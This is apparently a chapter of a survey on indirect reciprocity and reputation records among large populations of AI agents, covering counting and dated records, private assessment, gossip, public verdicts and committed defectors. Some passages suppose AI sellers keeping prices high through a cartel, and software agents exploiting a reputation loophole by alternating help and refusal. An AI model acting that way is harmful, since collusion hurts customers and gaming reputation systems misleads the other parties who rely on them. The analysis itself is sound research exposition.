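Players follow a strategy called GrimK, in which two partners cooperate if both of their counts are below a limit K and otherwise both defect. A player whose count reaches K is excluded for the rest of its life. A good player who defects on an excluded one adds to its own count, as under image scoring, so K must be high enough to allow for justified refusals as well as errors.

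This strategy has to give agents a reason to cooperate with good partners and to refuse excluded ones. One more recorded defection reduces the cooperation an agent later receives by an amount that doesn't depend on who the partner was. This reduction has to be more than g, or the agent would cheat a cooperator, and less than l, or the agent would cooperate even with an excluded partner to protect its own count. In the donation game, g and l are equal, so no reduction can meet both requirements.

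In a variant of the running example, an agent that cooperates with a defector loses 5 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation still gives each agent 2, and an agent that cheats a cooperator still gets 3. Joint work is often like this, because a task that two agents can manage may ruin one left to do it alone. The game now has g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, values that Clark and colleagues also use.

### One population in numbers

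Let δ be 0.8, so an agent expects four more rounds, and let e be 2% and K be 2. Suppose 64.7% of agents are good and 35.3% are excluded. A good agent's count then goes up in 36.6% of rounds, nearly always because it has met an excluded partner. Allowing for the chance of leaving after each round, 59.4% of newcomers stay long enough to get a first recorded defection, and 59.4% of those get a second. The product is 35.3%, the excluded share we assumed, so this is a steady state.

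Clark and colleagues found that the same population has two other steady states, with 91.8% and 98.6% of agents good. Their formulas show what one more defection costs an agent in each:

| Share of good agents | Cost to a newcomer (must be above 1) | Cost to an agent on its last chance (must be below 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 64.7% | 1.22 | 2.06 |
| 91.8% | 1.47 | 5.14 |
| 98.6% | 0.82 | 6.80 |

Only the worst of the three is an equilibrium. At 98.6%, newcomers would cheat, because so few agents ever reach the limit that one defection hardly matters. Agents on their last chance would deviate in the other direction, by cooperating with excluded partners. A population that starts with blank records and follows the strategy moves towards 98.6%, so it would not stay cooperative if its members were free to do what benefited them most.

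In the equilibrium, both partners are in good standing in only 42% of pairs, and the partners in all other pairs defect. No agent has ever cheated, and the excluded agents all lost their standing through errors and through punishing others who had lost theirs the same way.

### How many agents end up excluded

The general condition follows from the same two losses. Suppose that lives are long and errors are rare, and let h be the share of good agents. If mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 1, a good agent on average earns h per round and meets an excluded agent every 1/(1 − h) rounds. Each such meeting adds a defection to its record. One extra defection therefore brings its exclusion forward by 1/(1 − h) rounds and reduces its total payoff by h/(1 − h), if it lives long enough to be excluded.

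An agent on its last chance almost certainly will be, so it loses h/(1 − h). A newcomer lives to reach the limit only with probability 1 − h, as in the worked example, so its expected loss is just h. Newcomers cooperate with good partners if h is above g. Agents on their last chance refuse excluded partners if h/(1 − h) is below l, which means that h is below l/(1 + l). Both can be true only if

g < l/(1 + l).

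With g = 0.5, l has to be more than 1. If l is 2.5, at most 71% of agents can have good records in the limit of long lives and rare errors, so at least 29% are excluded and at most about half of all pairs cooperate. Clark and colleagues prove that no other strategy that sorts records into good and bad and makes bad ones permanent can do better in that limit.

The limit K also needs careful tuning. If agents expect fifty more deals and errors are still at 2%, only K = 19 works under their formulas. At that equilibrium, 43% of agents are excluded and 32% of pairs cooperate.

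Price fixing, for example, meets the condition. Suppose two sellers each charge either 10 or 6, the cheaper one gets the customer, and they split the revenue if they charge the same. Both get 5 at the high price and 3 at the low one, while a seller that undercuts gets 6 and leaves the other with nothing, so g is 0.5 and l is 1.5. In principle, AI sellers could keep prices high among strangers using only a count of each seller's past price cuts, although at least 40% of them would be excluded from the cartel.

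### Dating the entries

Counting is inefficient because each entry affects an agent for the rest of its life. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark and colleagues instead date the entries and divide the rounds among separate games, much as Ellison did. Partners consult only the entries whose age is a multiple of some number N. If N is 50, they look at what each of them did 50 rounds ago, 100 rounds ago, and so on, and defect if either of them defected in any of those rounds.

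When agents expect fifty more deals, 63% of them have been around for less than fifty rounds, so they have no entry old enough to count. With an error rate of 2%, the formulas predict that 97% of agents have a good record in any given round and 95% of pairs cooperate. A defection now reduces an agent's expected payoff fifty rounds later by about 1.10, just more than the 1 it gains. Unlike the version with a limit of 19, this one has only one steady state, so the population returns to it after an accident.

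When lives are long and errors rare, dated action records can bring cooperation close to 100% whenever g is less than 1 and l is larger than g. If g is 1 or more, l has to exceed g + g². The threshold for l therefore jumps from 1 to 2 when g reaches 1.

In these harsher games, some agents must cooperate with everyone, including partners who are certain to defect. Clark and colleagues call these agents supercooperators. They have one chance left and would rather accept the loss l than be excluded. Because they refuse nobody, their counts rise slowly and fewer of them end up excluded. The other agents then have fewer excluded partners to refuse, so their counts rise more slowly too.

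None of this helps with the donation game. Clark and colleagues prove that if g is at least as large as l, universal defection is the only strict equilibrium under any action record, however detailed. Two agents with identical records must do the same thing when they meet. If they cooperate, the future reward must exceed g, the payoff they lose by cooperating with a cooperator. They would lose l by cooperating with a defector, and l is no larger than g, so they would cooperate with anybody. If they defect on each other, they would defect on anybody. Every agent therefore treats all partners alike, so a good record earns no better treatment than a bad one and nobody has a reason to cooperate.

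Leimar and Hammerstein had raised this objection against image scoring. The theorem extends it to every possible record of an agent's own actions. Takahashi's equilibrium, in which players are indifferent, is exempt only because it isn't strict.

### What a richer record buys

An outcome record solves the problem with very little extra information. When Boris refuses Amara, she also refuses him, so his record shows a mutual refusal. If he had cheated a cooperator, his record would show that he refused and his partner helped. Nobody has to look up Amara's reputation, or the reputations of the agents she dealt with before.

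Clark and colleagues use the following rule to prove that outcome records can support nearly full cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma when agents live long and errors are rare. An agent stays in good standing as long as each of its deals ends in mutual cooperation or mutual defection. After any other outcome it enters bad standing, where it and its partners defect until it has been through M mutual defections. M must be large enough to deter cheating but small enough that few agents are in bad standing at a time.

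In the original running example, M = 1 is enough. Suppose again that agents expect fifty more deals, and that 2% of mutual cooperation is entered wrongly in an agent's record. Then 98% of agents are in good standing. An agent that cheats gains 1 and loses about 1.85 in the next round, after which everyone treats it as before.

| What the record holds | Pairs that cooperate in the donation game | Pairs that cooperate if helping a defector costs 5 |
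|---|---|---|
| A count of the agent's own defections | None | 32% |
| Dated entries for the agent's own defections | None | 95% |
| Both partners' actions in each deal | 96% | 96% |

(All three rows assume an error rate of 2% and fifty more deals, and count only strict equilibria.)

According to Clark and colleagues, eBay shows a buyer how a seller has behaved but nothing about the seller's past customers, whereas Airbnb lets users look up the feedback that their current partner left about earlier partners. They suggest that being able to tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one is a reason to prefer Airbnb's design.

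But outcome records require both partners to commit themselves before either sees what the other does. Suppose that Amara, who is in bad standing, can move first and cooperates. Her partner's record will depend only on their two actions, so his best reply is to cooperate, as it would be with anyone else, and Amara is not penalised for her bad standing. Labels that take account of the partner's label avoid this problem. Outcome records also can't excuse a refusal when only one side has anything to give, as in Nowak and Sigmund's game, because the recipient takes no action that could explain the refusal. AI agents that do each other favours at different times would therefore need labels.

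Agents can also manage with a plain action record if they are able to walk away. Add a third option to the running example, which leaves both partners with 0 if either one chooses it. Walking away from a cooperator means giving up 2, so nobody is tempted to misuse it, and the log can count defections while leaving walking away unpunished. Boris walks away from Amara and his record stays clean. (For the incentives to be strict, turning up for a deal that the partner abandons must cost a little.)

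Clark and colleagues connect this to a dispute about human cooperation. Boyd, Bowles, Gintis and others have argued that selfish motives cannot explain it, partly because it is so hard to tell a deserved punishment from an offence. Baumard and Guala reply that people mostly just avoid cheats. The theorems partly support both sides, because this confusion is a serious obstacle in the plain prisoner's dilemma but disappears once players can exit.

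### When honest deals often fail

Clark and colleagues' strongest results hold when errors are rare. Fudenberg and Wolitzky keep the same turnover but let honest deals fail with a substantial probability, 1 − p. In their model, a record shows only whether each deal succeeded, and a deal always fails if either side defects.

This record is cruder than an action record, since it doesn't show whose fault a failure was, and yet it works in the donation game. An agent paired with a defector will have a failure on its record whatever it does. It therefore can't protect its record by cooperating, and it may as well save the cost. That removes the requirement involving l. The other requirement remains, that a good agent must lose more than g by cheating, and it limits the share h of good agents through

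ph(1 − h)/(1 − ph) ≥ g.

In the running example, where g is 0.5, the best possible outcomes are:

| Honest deals that fail | Agents excluded | Share of the full cooperative payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 5% | 6% | 88% |
| 10% | 17% | 69% |
| 11.1% | 25% | 56% |
| More than 11.1% | All | 0% |

Cooperation collapses abruptly as failures become more common. A slight rise in the failure rate can cut a population's payoff from more than half of the possible amount to zero.

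These figures assume tolerant contagion, in which a lottery decides whether a failure permanently excludes the partners. For agents that expect fifty more deals and see 5% of honest deals fail, the chance of exclusion is about one in 84 per failure. This small chance is enough to deter cheating because an excluded agent would lose about 90 in payoffs.

Software could easily run such a lottery. It would be harder to get agents and their owners to accept that one failure in 84 ends an agent's career when they know that nearly all excluded agents are innocent. Everyone in these models responds to incentives, so none of the figures account for agents that defect regardless of incentives.

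### Who writes the record

So far this section has taken records as given. Clark and colleagues leave open where they would come from, but point out that action records should be fairly easy to collect. An agent that reports only what its partner did has no reason to lie, because the report doesn't affect its own record. Outcome records also include the reporter's own action, so an agent that had cheated would have a reason to claim falsely that both sides defected.

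Records are even less reliable if their owners can edit them. *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) shows that if players can erase their action records, no strict equilibrium supports cooperation. An agent that can take a new name can discard a bad record in much the same way.

Pei studies a subtler kind of editing, in which players decide entry by entry what to disclose. His example is restaurants that pay customers to remove bad reviews from Yelp. After each deal, a player sees the signal its action produced and either adds that signal to its record or erases it. Players can't invent signals. Their partners see the remaining entries but not the number of past deals.

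Pei proves that in every equilibrium, players with long enough lives almost always defect. A player can always keep its present record by erasing whatever happens next, so its prospects never get worse and fear of a bad record can't motivate it to cooperate. It will cooperate only if a new good entry would improve its prospects by more than the payoff it gives up by cooperating. Because its prospects can improve only so far, this can happen only a limited number of times.

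Until now, δ has represented both how much an agent values the next round and how long it will take part. Separating the two shows how tight this limit is. Suppose an agent gives the next round a weight of 50/51, so that all its future rounds together count for as much as fifty rounds now, but it will actually take part in a million. In the running example it can never expect more than 3 per round, so its whole future is worth at most 150 to it today. Each act of cooperation lowers its current payoff by 1 and must improve its prospects by at least that much, so it will cooperate at most about 150 times and defect in the remaining rounds. Pei shows that this conclusion holds however patient the players are, as long as their lives are long enough, and that it still holds if there is a small charge for erasing an entry.

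Players with lives of intermediate length can sustain some cooperation, but only when g is larger than l. Pei's example divides them into juniors, who have never cooperated, and seniors, who have cooperated at least once. Seniors defect on everyone. Juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other, in order to become seniors. They must be more willing to cooperate with partners who defect than with partners who may cooperate, which is why l must be smaller than g. If lives are too long, there are so many seniors that it isn't worth cooperating to become one.

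Clark and colleagues' condition for action records that nobody can edit is the reverse, since they need l to be larger than g. The donation game, where the two are equal, fails under both. (Pei's result for this case covers purifiable equilibria.)

Pei's theorem points to a risk when AI agents present their own references or their owners can have bad entries removed. It assumes that partners cannot tell when entries are missing. If a log numbered every deal an agent took part in, partners could see any gaps and treat them as defections.

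Sometimes the platform deletes entries. Li and Lukyanov (2026), in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, study how much good a record can do if it holds a single bit and only one future partner sees it. Each agent has two deals, one when young with an old partner and one when old with a young partner. An agent that defects on a cooperator gets a stigma, which its next partner will see.

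Honest agents cooperate with anyone who has a clear record and defect on anyone with a stigma. The rest are strategic. They always defect in their second deal because it is their last, but they may cooperate in the first so that they enter the second with a clear record and can exploit their partner. They differ in how much they lose by cooperating with a defector. This loss is private and lies between 0 and 1, in units where mutual cooperation yields 1.

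If defecting on a cooperator pays 1.5, as in the running example after rescaling, the outcome depends on the share of honest agents:

- Up to one third, every strategic agent defects when young.
- Between one third and one half, those with the least to lose cooperate with clear partners.
- From one half upwards, all young strategic agents cooperate with clear partners.

When the payoff from defecting against a cooperator is more than 2, there is a range of values for the share of honest agents where the young strategic agents might either all cooperate with clear partners or all defect against them, depending on what they expect of each other. Within this range, a higher share of honest agents makes it easier to tip the population into cooperation.

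Li and Lukyanov then let the platform clear a stigma, with some probability, before the next partner sees it. This forgiveness weakens the incentive to cooperate. When the payoff for cheating is 1.5, getting all the young strategic agents to cooperate requires an honest share of 50% if the platform never clears a stigma, 59% if it clears one in five, and 80% if it clears half. If it clears two thirds or more, no mixture of honest and strategic agents gets them all to cooperate.

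These agents know which deal is their last, whereas Clark and colleagues' players never do. An AI instance started for a single task may be able to tell when the task is nearly finished. If it can, a record that ends with the instance gives it no reason to cooperate in its final deal.

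## When observers disagree, 2018 to 2026

Ohtsuki and Iwasa's results for the leading eight assume that everyone holds the same opinion of each player. Under private assessment, each player keeps its own list of who is good and who is bad, based on the deals it has seen. A million agents then hold a trillion opinions in total, rather than a million. Two agents may disagree because one missed or misread a deal. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, point out that people can also disagree when they all have the same information, as they do on many online platforms, because they weigh it differently.

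### How one misperception spreads

Suppose Boris, Chen and Dina all use stern judging, under which a donor should help good recipients and refuse bad ones. At first they all consider one another good.

1. Boris is the donor and Chen the recipient. Boris helps, but Dina mistakes this for a refusal. She now considers Boris bad, while Chen considers him good.
2. Dina is the donor and Boris the recipient. She refuses him, which is correct in her own eyes. Boris and Chen see her refuse a good player, so they now consider her bad.
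3. Chen is the donor and Dina the recipient. He refuses her and Boris approves. Dina still considers herself good, so she now considers Chen bad.

All three followed the same rule and only one observation was wrong, yet Dina now considers the other two bad and they consider her bad.

Dina could not have ended the disagreement by helping Boris. Chen would have approved, but anyone who shared Dina's opinion of Boris would have disapproved. Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about a recipient will also disagree about the donor, whatever the donor does, unless one of them makes a further mistake.

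It follows that even rare mistakes eventually make opinions worthless. Let d be the chance that two agents disagree about a third, and u the chance that exactly one of them misjudges a given deal. Once every agent has acted as a donor, the chance of disagreement is

d(1 − u) + (1 − d)u,

which keeps rising until d is one half. If each agent misjudges 1% of deals, two agents disagree about 17% of the others after ten rounds and 43% after fifty. At one half, they agree no more often than if they had tossed coins.

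Simple standing is much less vulnerable to disagreement among observers. Helping always earns a good reputation under that rule, so observers who disagree about a recipient still agree about a donor who helps. Their disagreement spreads only when the donor refuses, which is rare in a cooperative population.

### How the leading eight fared

Hilbe and colleagues simulated groups of 50 players with b = 5 and c = 1. The donor and recipient always learned what the donor had done, and each of the other players had a 90% chance of seeing it. Anyone who learned of an action misread it 5% of the time. Players could follow one of the leading eight rules, help everyone, or help no one. They tended to copy players who earned more and very occasionally switched to a random strategy.

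The eight rules differ in three verdicts, all on donors who meet bad recipients. The table gives these verdicts and the share of the time that players used each rule when it competed with the two unconditional strategies.

| Rule | Good donor helps | Bad donor helps | Bad donor refuses | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | Good | Bad | 30% |
| L2 (consistent standing) | Bad | Good | Bad | 89% |
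| L3 (simple standing) | Good | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | 0.1% |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L6 (stern judging) | Bad | Bad | Good | 0% |
| L7 (staying) | Good | Bad | Bad | 24% |
| L8 (judging) | Bad | Bad | Bad | 50% |

The four rules that almost disappeared all count it as good when one bad player refuses to help another. So a defector can earn a good reputation just by meeting another defector, which becomes easier as defectors multiply. In a population with equal numbers of rule-followers, unconditional helpers and defectors, followers of these four rules considered between 31% and 50% of the defectors good. Once a whole group had turned to defection, a single player with any other strategy had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of converting it back.

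The 50% for judging is misleading. Its followers came to consider everyone bad and so helped nobody, which made them indistinguishable from defectors.

Under L1 and staying, the groups cycled through three strategies. Unconditional helpers replaced the rule-followers, defectors replaced the helpers, and eventually rule-followers replaced the defectors. Defection lasted longest, about two thirds of the time.

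Only consistent standing did well against both rivals, but the cooperation rate still rarely exceeded 65%. Its followers always recover from a single disagreement, but recovery can take so long that new mistakes accumulate. Hilbe and colleagues also found that other rules could displace it, including some that differed from it in a single entry.

### Which rules stay stable

In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) asked whether a rule can survive once everybody uses it. They worked out mathematically how opinions are distributed in a very large population where everyone sees every deal and independently misjudges some. They tested each of the 16 possible second-order rules against the other 15.

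Stern judging is never stable, no matter how rare mistakes are. Half of the population considers any given player good, whether that player follows the rule or always defects, so defectors receive as much help as anyone else and do better because they give none.

Simple standing can be stable. If agents misjudge a small share e of deals, about 1 − 2e of the population considers a player who follows the rule good, and agents give help at the same rate. With an error rate of 10%, the rule resists all 15 rivals when b/c is between 1.92 and 4.38, a range that includes the running example. The range widens as errors become rarer.

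Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's result seems to contradict that of Hilbe and colleagues, whose simulated players almost never used simple standing. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the difference to method. They test whether a few newcomers can displace an established rule, whereas the outcome of the simulations also depends on chance events in a small group and on whether cooperation can restart after it collapses. Stability against newcomers matters more to a developer who can start a million agents on the same rule, although it doesn't guarantee that the agents would recover from a large accident.

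The same two researchers then tested all of the leading eight in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, with less encouraging results for the running example. They found that L1, L3, L4 and L7, which approve of good donors who help bad recipients, keep cooperation close to 100% when errors are rare, but resist unconditional helpers only if b/c is below 2.

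With b = 3, c = 1 and a 1% error rate, a follower of simple standing gives and receives help about 98% of the time and earns 1.96 per round. An unconditional helper always gives, and 99% of the population considers it good, so it earns 2.97 − 1 = 1.97. This tiny advantage lets unconditional helpers spread, and defectors can then exploit them.

The earlier paper missed this threat because its most generous invaders meant to consider everybody good but misjudged players as often as everyone else did. They sometimes refused a good player by mistake and lost their own good reputation. An agent programmed to help whoever asks would never refuse a good player.

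L2 and L5 disapprove of good donors who help bad recipients, so they are better at keeping unconditional helpers out. But they allow more disagreement, and the cooperation rate is only about 80% even when misjudgements are rare. Stern judging and judging also disapprove of bad donors who help bad recipients, so observers who disagree have almost no way to return to agreement. The cooperation rate under these two never exceeds 50%.

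### Gossip

In all these models, players form their opinions without talking to each other. Hilbe and colleagues cite experimental evidence that gossip can change people's beliefs and align their later behaviour even when everyone has witnessed the same event. They suggest that rules that fail under private assessment may sustain full cooperation if people share and discuss what they know. Pires (2025) writes in *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* that most models assume either no gossip or gossip fast enough to make all opinions match, though a 2024 model by Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin allows for partial gossip.

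Whether a large population corrects its mistakes depends partly on how agents use what they hear. Suppose 5% of a million agents have misread a deal. If every agent then copies the opinion of one other agent picked at random, about 5% will still be wrong, because agents copy wrong opinions as readily as right ones. Chance would eventually eliminate one of the two opinions, but only after a number of rounds comparable to the size of the population.

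Asking several agents works far better. If each agent asks three others and adopts the majority opinion, the share in the minority falls from 5% to 0.7%, then to 0.016%, and after a third round of questions to less than one in ten million. This takes nine questions per agent for each action that they have to judge. (These figures are a rough calculation for the running example, not a result from the literature, and they assume that everyone answers honestly.)

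The majority can be wrong. If many of the agents are copies of one model and misread a deal in the same way, gossip will spread their mistake to everyone else. This is unfair to the donor, but under stern judging a shared mistake does much less damage than a disagreement, because the next partner can refuse to help the donor without hurting its own reputation with anyone.

### A public verdict

A public institution could judge each deal and broadcast its verdict. If everyone listened and accepted the verdicts, this would restore the shared reputations assumed in the original leading-eight results. This raises the question of how many verdicts an agent has to hear.

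Suppose that a million agents use stern judging, with b = 3 and c = 1, and that both the agents and the institution misjudge 5% of deals. An agent adopts every verdict it hears and judges the remaining deals for itself. Each agent gives and receives once per round. The following figures are again a rough calculation and not a published result:

| Verdicts an agent hears | Chance that two agents disagree about a third | Deals in which the donor helps | Payoff from following the rule | Payoff of a lone defector |
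|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 41% | 59% | 1.18 | 1.23 |
| 25% | 26% | 73% | 1.46 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 13% | 86% | 1.71 | 0.51 |
| All | 0% | 95% | 1.90 | 0.29 |

Defecting stops being profitable when agents hear about one verdict in nine. That is enough because disagreements build up slowly. Agents who hear the same verdict return to a shared opinion of one player, so they also agree on how others should treat that player next. Stern judging penalises agents who help bad players, so unconditional helpers don't gain the advantage they have under simple standing.

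If an institution of this kind took bribes or favoured one developer's agents, it could make defectors look good to everyone who followed its judgements. Agents that ignored it and refused to cooperate with those defectors would then look like defectors themselves.

### Judging less harshly

Agents can also reduce the damage from disagreement by being more generous to each other, which requires no institution. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki list generosity among the mechanisms that earlier researchers found helpful under private assessment. An agent can be generous in its actions, by sometimes helping a recipient it considers bad, or in its judgments, by sometimes ignoring a verdict of "bad".

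In the last table's population with no institution, observers might sometimes forgive an agent, judging it good when it deserves a bad verdict. By the same kind of calculation, following the rule then earns more than defecting if the probability of forgiving is between about 24% and 58%. At 50%, donors help in 91% of deals, but a defector also gets help 56% of the time, so it earns 1.69 per round, only slightly less than the 1.82 that everyone else earns. Below about 24%, observers still disagree too often for the rule to earn more than defecting, and above about 58%, defectors earn the most.

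Graded scores can also make reputations less sensitive to mistakes. If an agent helps anyone with a score of at least 3 and Boris has a 5, one misread deal lowers his score to 4, and the agent still helps him. With only two possible reputations, the same mistake would make him bad. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* that this kind of scoring can keep cooperation stable.

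In *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, Lee, Murase and Baek (2021) let both reputations and the amount of help vary continuously. They found that cooperation needs a higher b/c if reputations respond only weakly to behaviour, or if donors respond only weakly to reputations. When observers missed some interactions, the main effect was to slow the population's return to a steady state. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki object that models like this one include only invaders whose behaviour is close to the established rule, not outright free-riders.

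Observers can also wait for more evidence. Suppose they look at a player's last two deals and consider the player bad only if both look bad. With a 5% error rate, donors who otherwise follow stern judging would help in over 99% of deals, while a player who always defects would get help about 10% of the time.

This result leaves a loophole, because an agent that helped and refused in alternate rounds would nearly always have one good deal on view. It would earn about 2.35 per round, compared with 1.99 for an honest agent. Graded scores can have the same loophole if each act of help adds one point and each refusal takes one away, because an agent well above the threshold could alternate forever without losing anyone's help. Software agents that search for profitable behaviour might well find this loophole.

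Observers can avoid the loophole by collecting several accounts of the same deal instead of combining different deals. Three independent accounts would cut the error rate from 5% to 0.7%. But this only slows the spread of disagreement. Under stern judging, two agents would still disagree about 38% of the others after fifty rounds.

### An artificial agent among people

In *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, Pires and Santos (2025) propose adding a participant that everybody deals with. The "punishment dilemma" is the problem Dina faced in the second step above, when others saw her act of punishment as an offence.

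In Pires and Santos's model, which involved no human participants, 100 adaptive players represent people and copy the most successful strategies. Each player helps everyone, helps no one or decides whom to help by reputation, and each forms its own private opinions of the others. The model also includes an artificial agent with a fixed strategy. The agent may have many copies, but they share one set of opinions and so never disagree. The adaptive players judge the artificial agent only by whether it helps. Pires and Santos base this assumption on evidence that people judge machines by their actions and other people by their intentions.

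Without an artificial agent, cooperation was close to zero under simple standing, stern judging and shunning (where only helping a good player earns a good reputation). Adding one that discriminated by reputation raised cooperation under every rule. The agent needed to take part in only a small share of people's interactions under simple standing, but a larger share under stern judging and shunning, where cooperation then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

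The artificial agent identifies defectors well because it judges people partly by how they treat it, not only by how they treat others whose reputations may be in dispute. It then helps cooperators and refuses defectors, which makes cooperating more advantageous. With b/c = 3 and simple standing, a population of defectors became mostly unconditional helpers, with some discriminators. Because unconditional helpers rely on the agent to refuse defectors, such a population would be vulnerable to defectors if the agent were switched off.

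An artificial agent's effect on cooperation depends on its strategy. An agent that helped everyone reduced cooperation under image scoring and simple standing because defectors could exploit its help. One that always defected reduced cooperation in most cases. Pires adds that in a related model with public reputations, a fixed prejudice against artificial agents undermined their benefit.

Agreement and cooperation did not always rise together. Disagreement fell under simple standing and stern judging but rose under shunning, where almost everyone had initially agreed that everyone was bad. When people applied stern judging to the artificial agent, as they did to each other, the agent could still raise cooperation but left their disagreements as large as before.

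### How much communication agreement takes

The amount of communication can be estimated for the running example. Suppose that each of a million agents acts once per round, and count one message whenever an agent receives one opinion or verdict about one player. The estimate below is not from the literature and covers only the messages that agents receive:

| How agents reach agreement | Messages per round |
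|---|---|
| Every agent asks nine others about every action | 9 trillion |
| Every agent hears every public verdict | 1 trillion |
| Every agent hears one public verdict in nine | 110 billion |
| Every agent looks up only its next partner | 1 million |

Hearing one verdict in nine is barely enough to deter defection, and agents would still have to watch and judge the other eight deals themselves. Software agents could hear every verdict. If a verdict takes one bit and a round lasts a second, each agent needs a connection of one megabit per second. But an instance that expects fifty more deals would receive fifty million verdicts and use only fifty.

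Looking up only the next partner reduces the total a millionfold, because agents don't need to agree about players they never meet. Someone still has to report each deal to the registry, which adds about another million messages per round. The agents also have to accept the registry's verdicts. If developers let their agents read the raw log and apply different rules, an agent that refuses a partner it judges bad by its own rule may look like a cheat to the others, even though they all read the same entries.

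## Players who always defect, 2018 to 2023

Ellison made contagion robust to occasional mistakes, but he warned that it would not survive a single "crazy" player who always defected. Sugaya and Wolitzky start their paper by quoting a passage in which he finds it fairly implausible that everyone in a large population would be rational. Every mechanism described so far deters cheating by making it unprofitable, so none of them deters a committed defector, an agent that defects whatever the incentives.

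A mistake happens once, and an amnesty wipes out its effects. A committed defector starts a new infection in the round after every amnesty.

Suppose that one agent in a million always defects, and that the others know this and follow the plain contagion strategy. Cooperation will collapse in about 20 rounds no matter what any other agent does. An honest and very patient agent meets cooperators for most of that time and earns about 40. If it instead defects from the first round, cooperation collapses about one round sooner, but the agent earns 3 in each of the 19 rounds before that, or about 57. These are rough figures for the running example. Every other agent can make the same calculation, so none of them has a reason to cooperate. Heller and Mohlin add that even a long run of cooperative partners wouldn't reassure an agent, because it would still think that contagion had probably begun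 elsewhere.

Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that no strategy, whether contagion or a cleverer one, can sustain much cooperation if the players are anonymous and unsure how many committed defectors there are.

### Why one more defector makes so little difference

In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, each player is either rational or committed to defecting. Nobody knows who is committed, but all players agree on the probability of each possible number of defectors. Players are anonymous in that they decide whether to cooperate before they can tell whom they face. A player's payoff therefore depends only on its own action and how many others cooperate.

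Suppose a rational agent, A, abandons its strategy and defects in every round. The other agents respond exactly as they would if A were a committed defector, so if there are 100 committed defectors, play proceeds as if there were 101.

To deter A from defecting, the others would have to cooperate much less when there are 101 defectors than when there are 100. They could agree to do this at one particular number, but not at every number. Suppose everyone sees every action, and all agents stop cooperating for good if they count more than 100 defectors. A's defection then matters only if exactly 100 of the others are committed to defecting, because with fewer the rest keep cooperating even if A defects, and with more they stop whatever A does.

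If each of the million agents independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being a committed defector, there will be 100 defectors on average, but there could easily be 90 or 110. The chance of exactly 100 is only 4%.

Sugaya and Wolitzky generalise this 4% as follows. Let q(n) be the probability, from a rational agent's point of view, that n of the others are committed defectors. The probability that n members of the whole population always defect is then q(n) if the agent follows its strategy and q(n − 1) if it always defects. Δ is the largest gap between the probabilities that these two distributions give to any set of values of n, so it measures how easily the others could detect the deviation. The distribution of defectors is "smooth" if Δ shrinks to zero as the population grows.

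The proof then takes three steps, with payoffs rescaled so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1:

1. In equilibrium, a rational agent must earn at least as much as it would by always defecting.
2. By always defecting, it would earn nearly as much as the committed defectors do. The shortfall is at most Δ.
3. Whenever a rational agent cooperates, a committed defector earns more than it does in that round, by at least some amount κ. Because rational agents can't earn much less than committed defectors overall, they can't cooperate often.

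After a small allowance for the case where there are no committed defectors at all, rational agents cooperate in at most a share

(1 + κ)/κ × Δ

of their deals, with later deals weighted by δ as usual.

In the running example, payoffs range from −1 to 3, a spread of 4, and defecting yields 1 more than cooperating. So κ is about 0.25, and the limit is 5Δ. If agents become committed defectors independently of one another, and the expected number of them is n, then Δ is about 1/√(2πn) unless n is very small.

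| Expected number of committed defectors | Δ | Most that rational agents can cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | No limit |
| 10 | 0.13 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 2% |

The formula is slightly loose because it covers every game of this kind. In the running example, a defector's payoff is always between 0 and 3, and with 100 defectors expected, there is almost certainly at least one. Using both facts in the same three steps lowers the limit from 20% to about 12%.

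The limit on cooperation depends on the expected number of committed defectors, not their share of the population. If one agent in 10,000 always defects, a million agents can cooperate at most 20% of the time, and a billion at most 0.6%.

### Patience and information don't help

The continuation probability δ doesn't appear in the formula, so greater patience can't make cooperation possible here. Many earlier impossibility results for large populations left that possibility open because they fixed the players' patience before increasing the population. The limit is the same for agents that expect fifty more deals and for agents that expect a billion, enough for each pair to meet about a thousand times.

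Better information doesn't raise the limit either, because the theorem covers populations in which everyone sees every action. The first section showed that a million agents who see everything need to expect only half a further round, but that calculation assumed they could recognise a cheat when they met one, and a complete record of everyone's actions doesn't help agents who can't.

The result also does not require perfectly random matching. Under Sugaya and Wolitzky's condition, some pairs in the running example could be up to 22% more likely to meet than others. The population can also include agents committed to other strategies, such as helping everyone.

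Uncertainty about the number of defectors does matter, because a cheat is safe only when nobody knows how many to expect. If every agent knew that exactly 100 agents were committed to defecting, a 101st defector would reveal that someone was cheating. Δ would then be 1, and agents who saw every action could cooperate until they counted 101 defectors.

A player may always defect because it misunderstands the situation, rather than because it is malicious or broken. Sugaya and Wolitzky also consider firms that sell the same product at a price that falls as total output rises. The "bad" firms don't realise that the others are trying to collude, so they produce the amount that would be best for them in ordinary competition. If the price is 1 minus total output and production is free, a successful cartel could earn a total profit of 0.25. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that total profit instead falls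 towards zero as the number of firms grows, however patient the firms are. The theorem that rules out useful cooperation among anonymous AI agents would therefore also rule out this kind of collusion among them.

### Knowing who the partner is

Agents that can recognise one another can fall back on private grudges, because a committed defector then spoils only its own relationships. But if agents expect 17 further rounds, grudges can deter cheating among at most 35 agents. Plain contagion could deter it among a million if there were no committed defectors.

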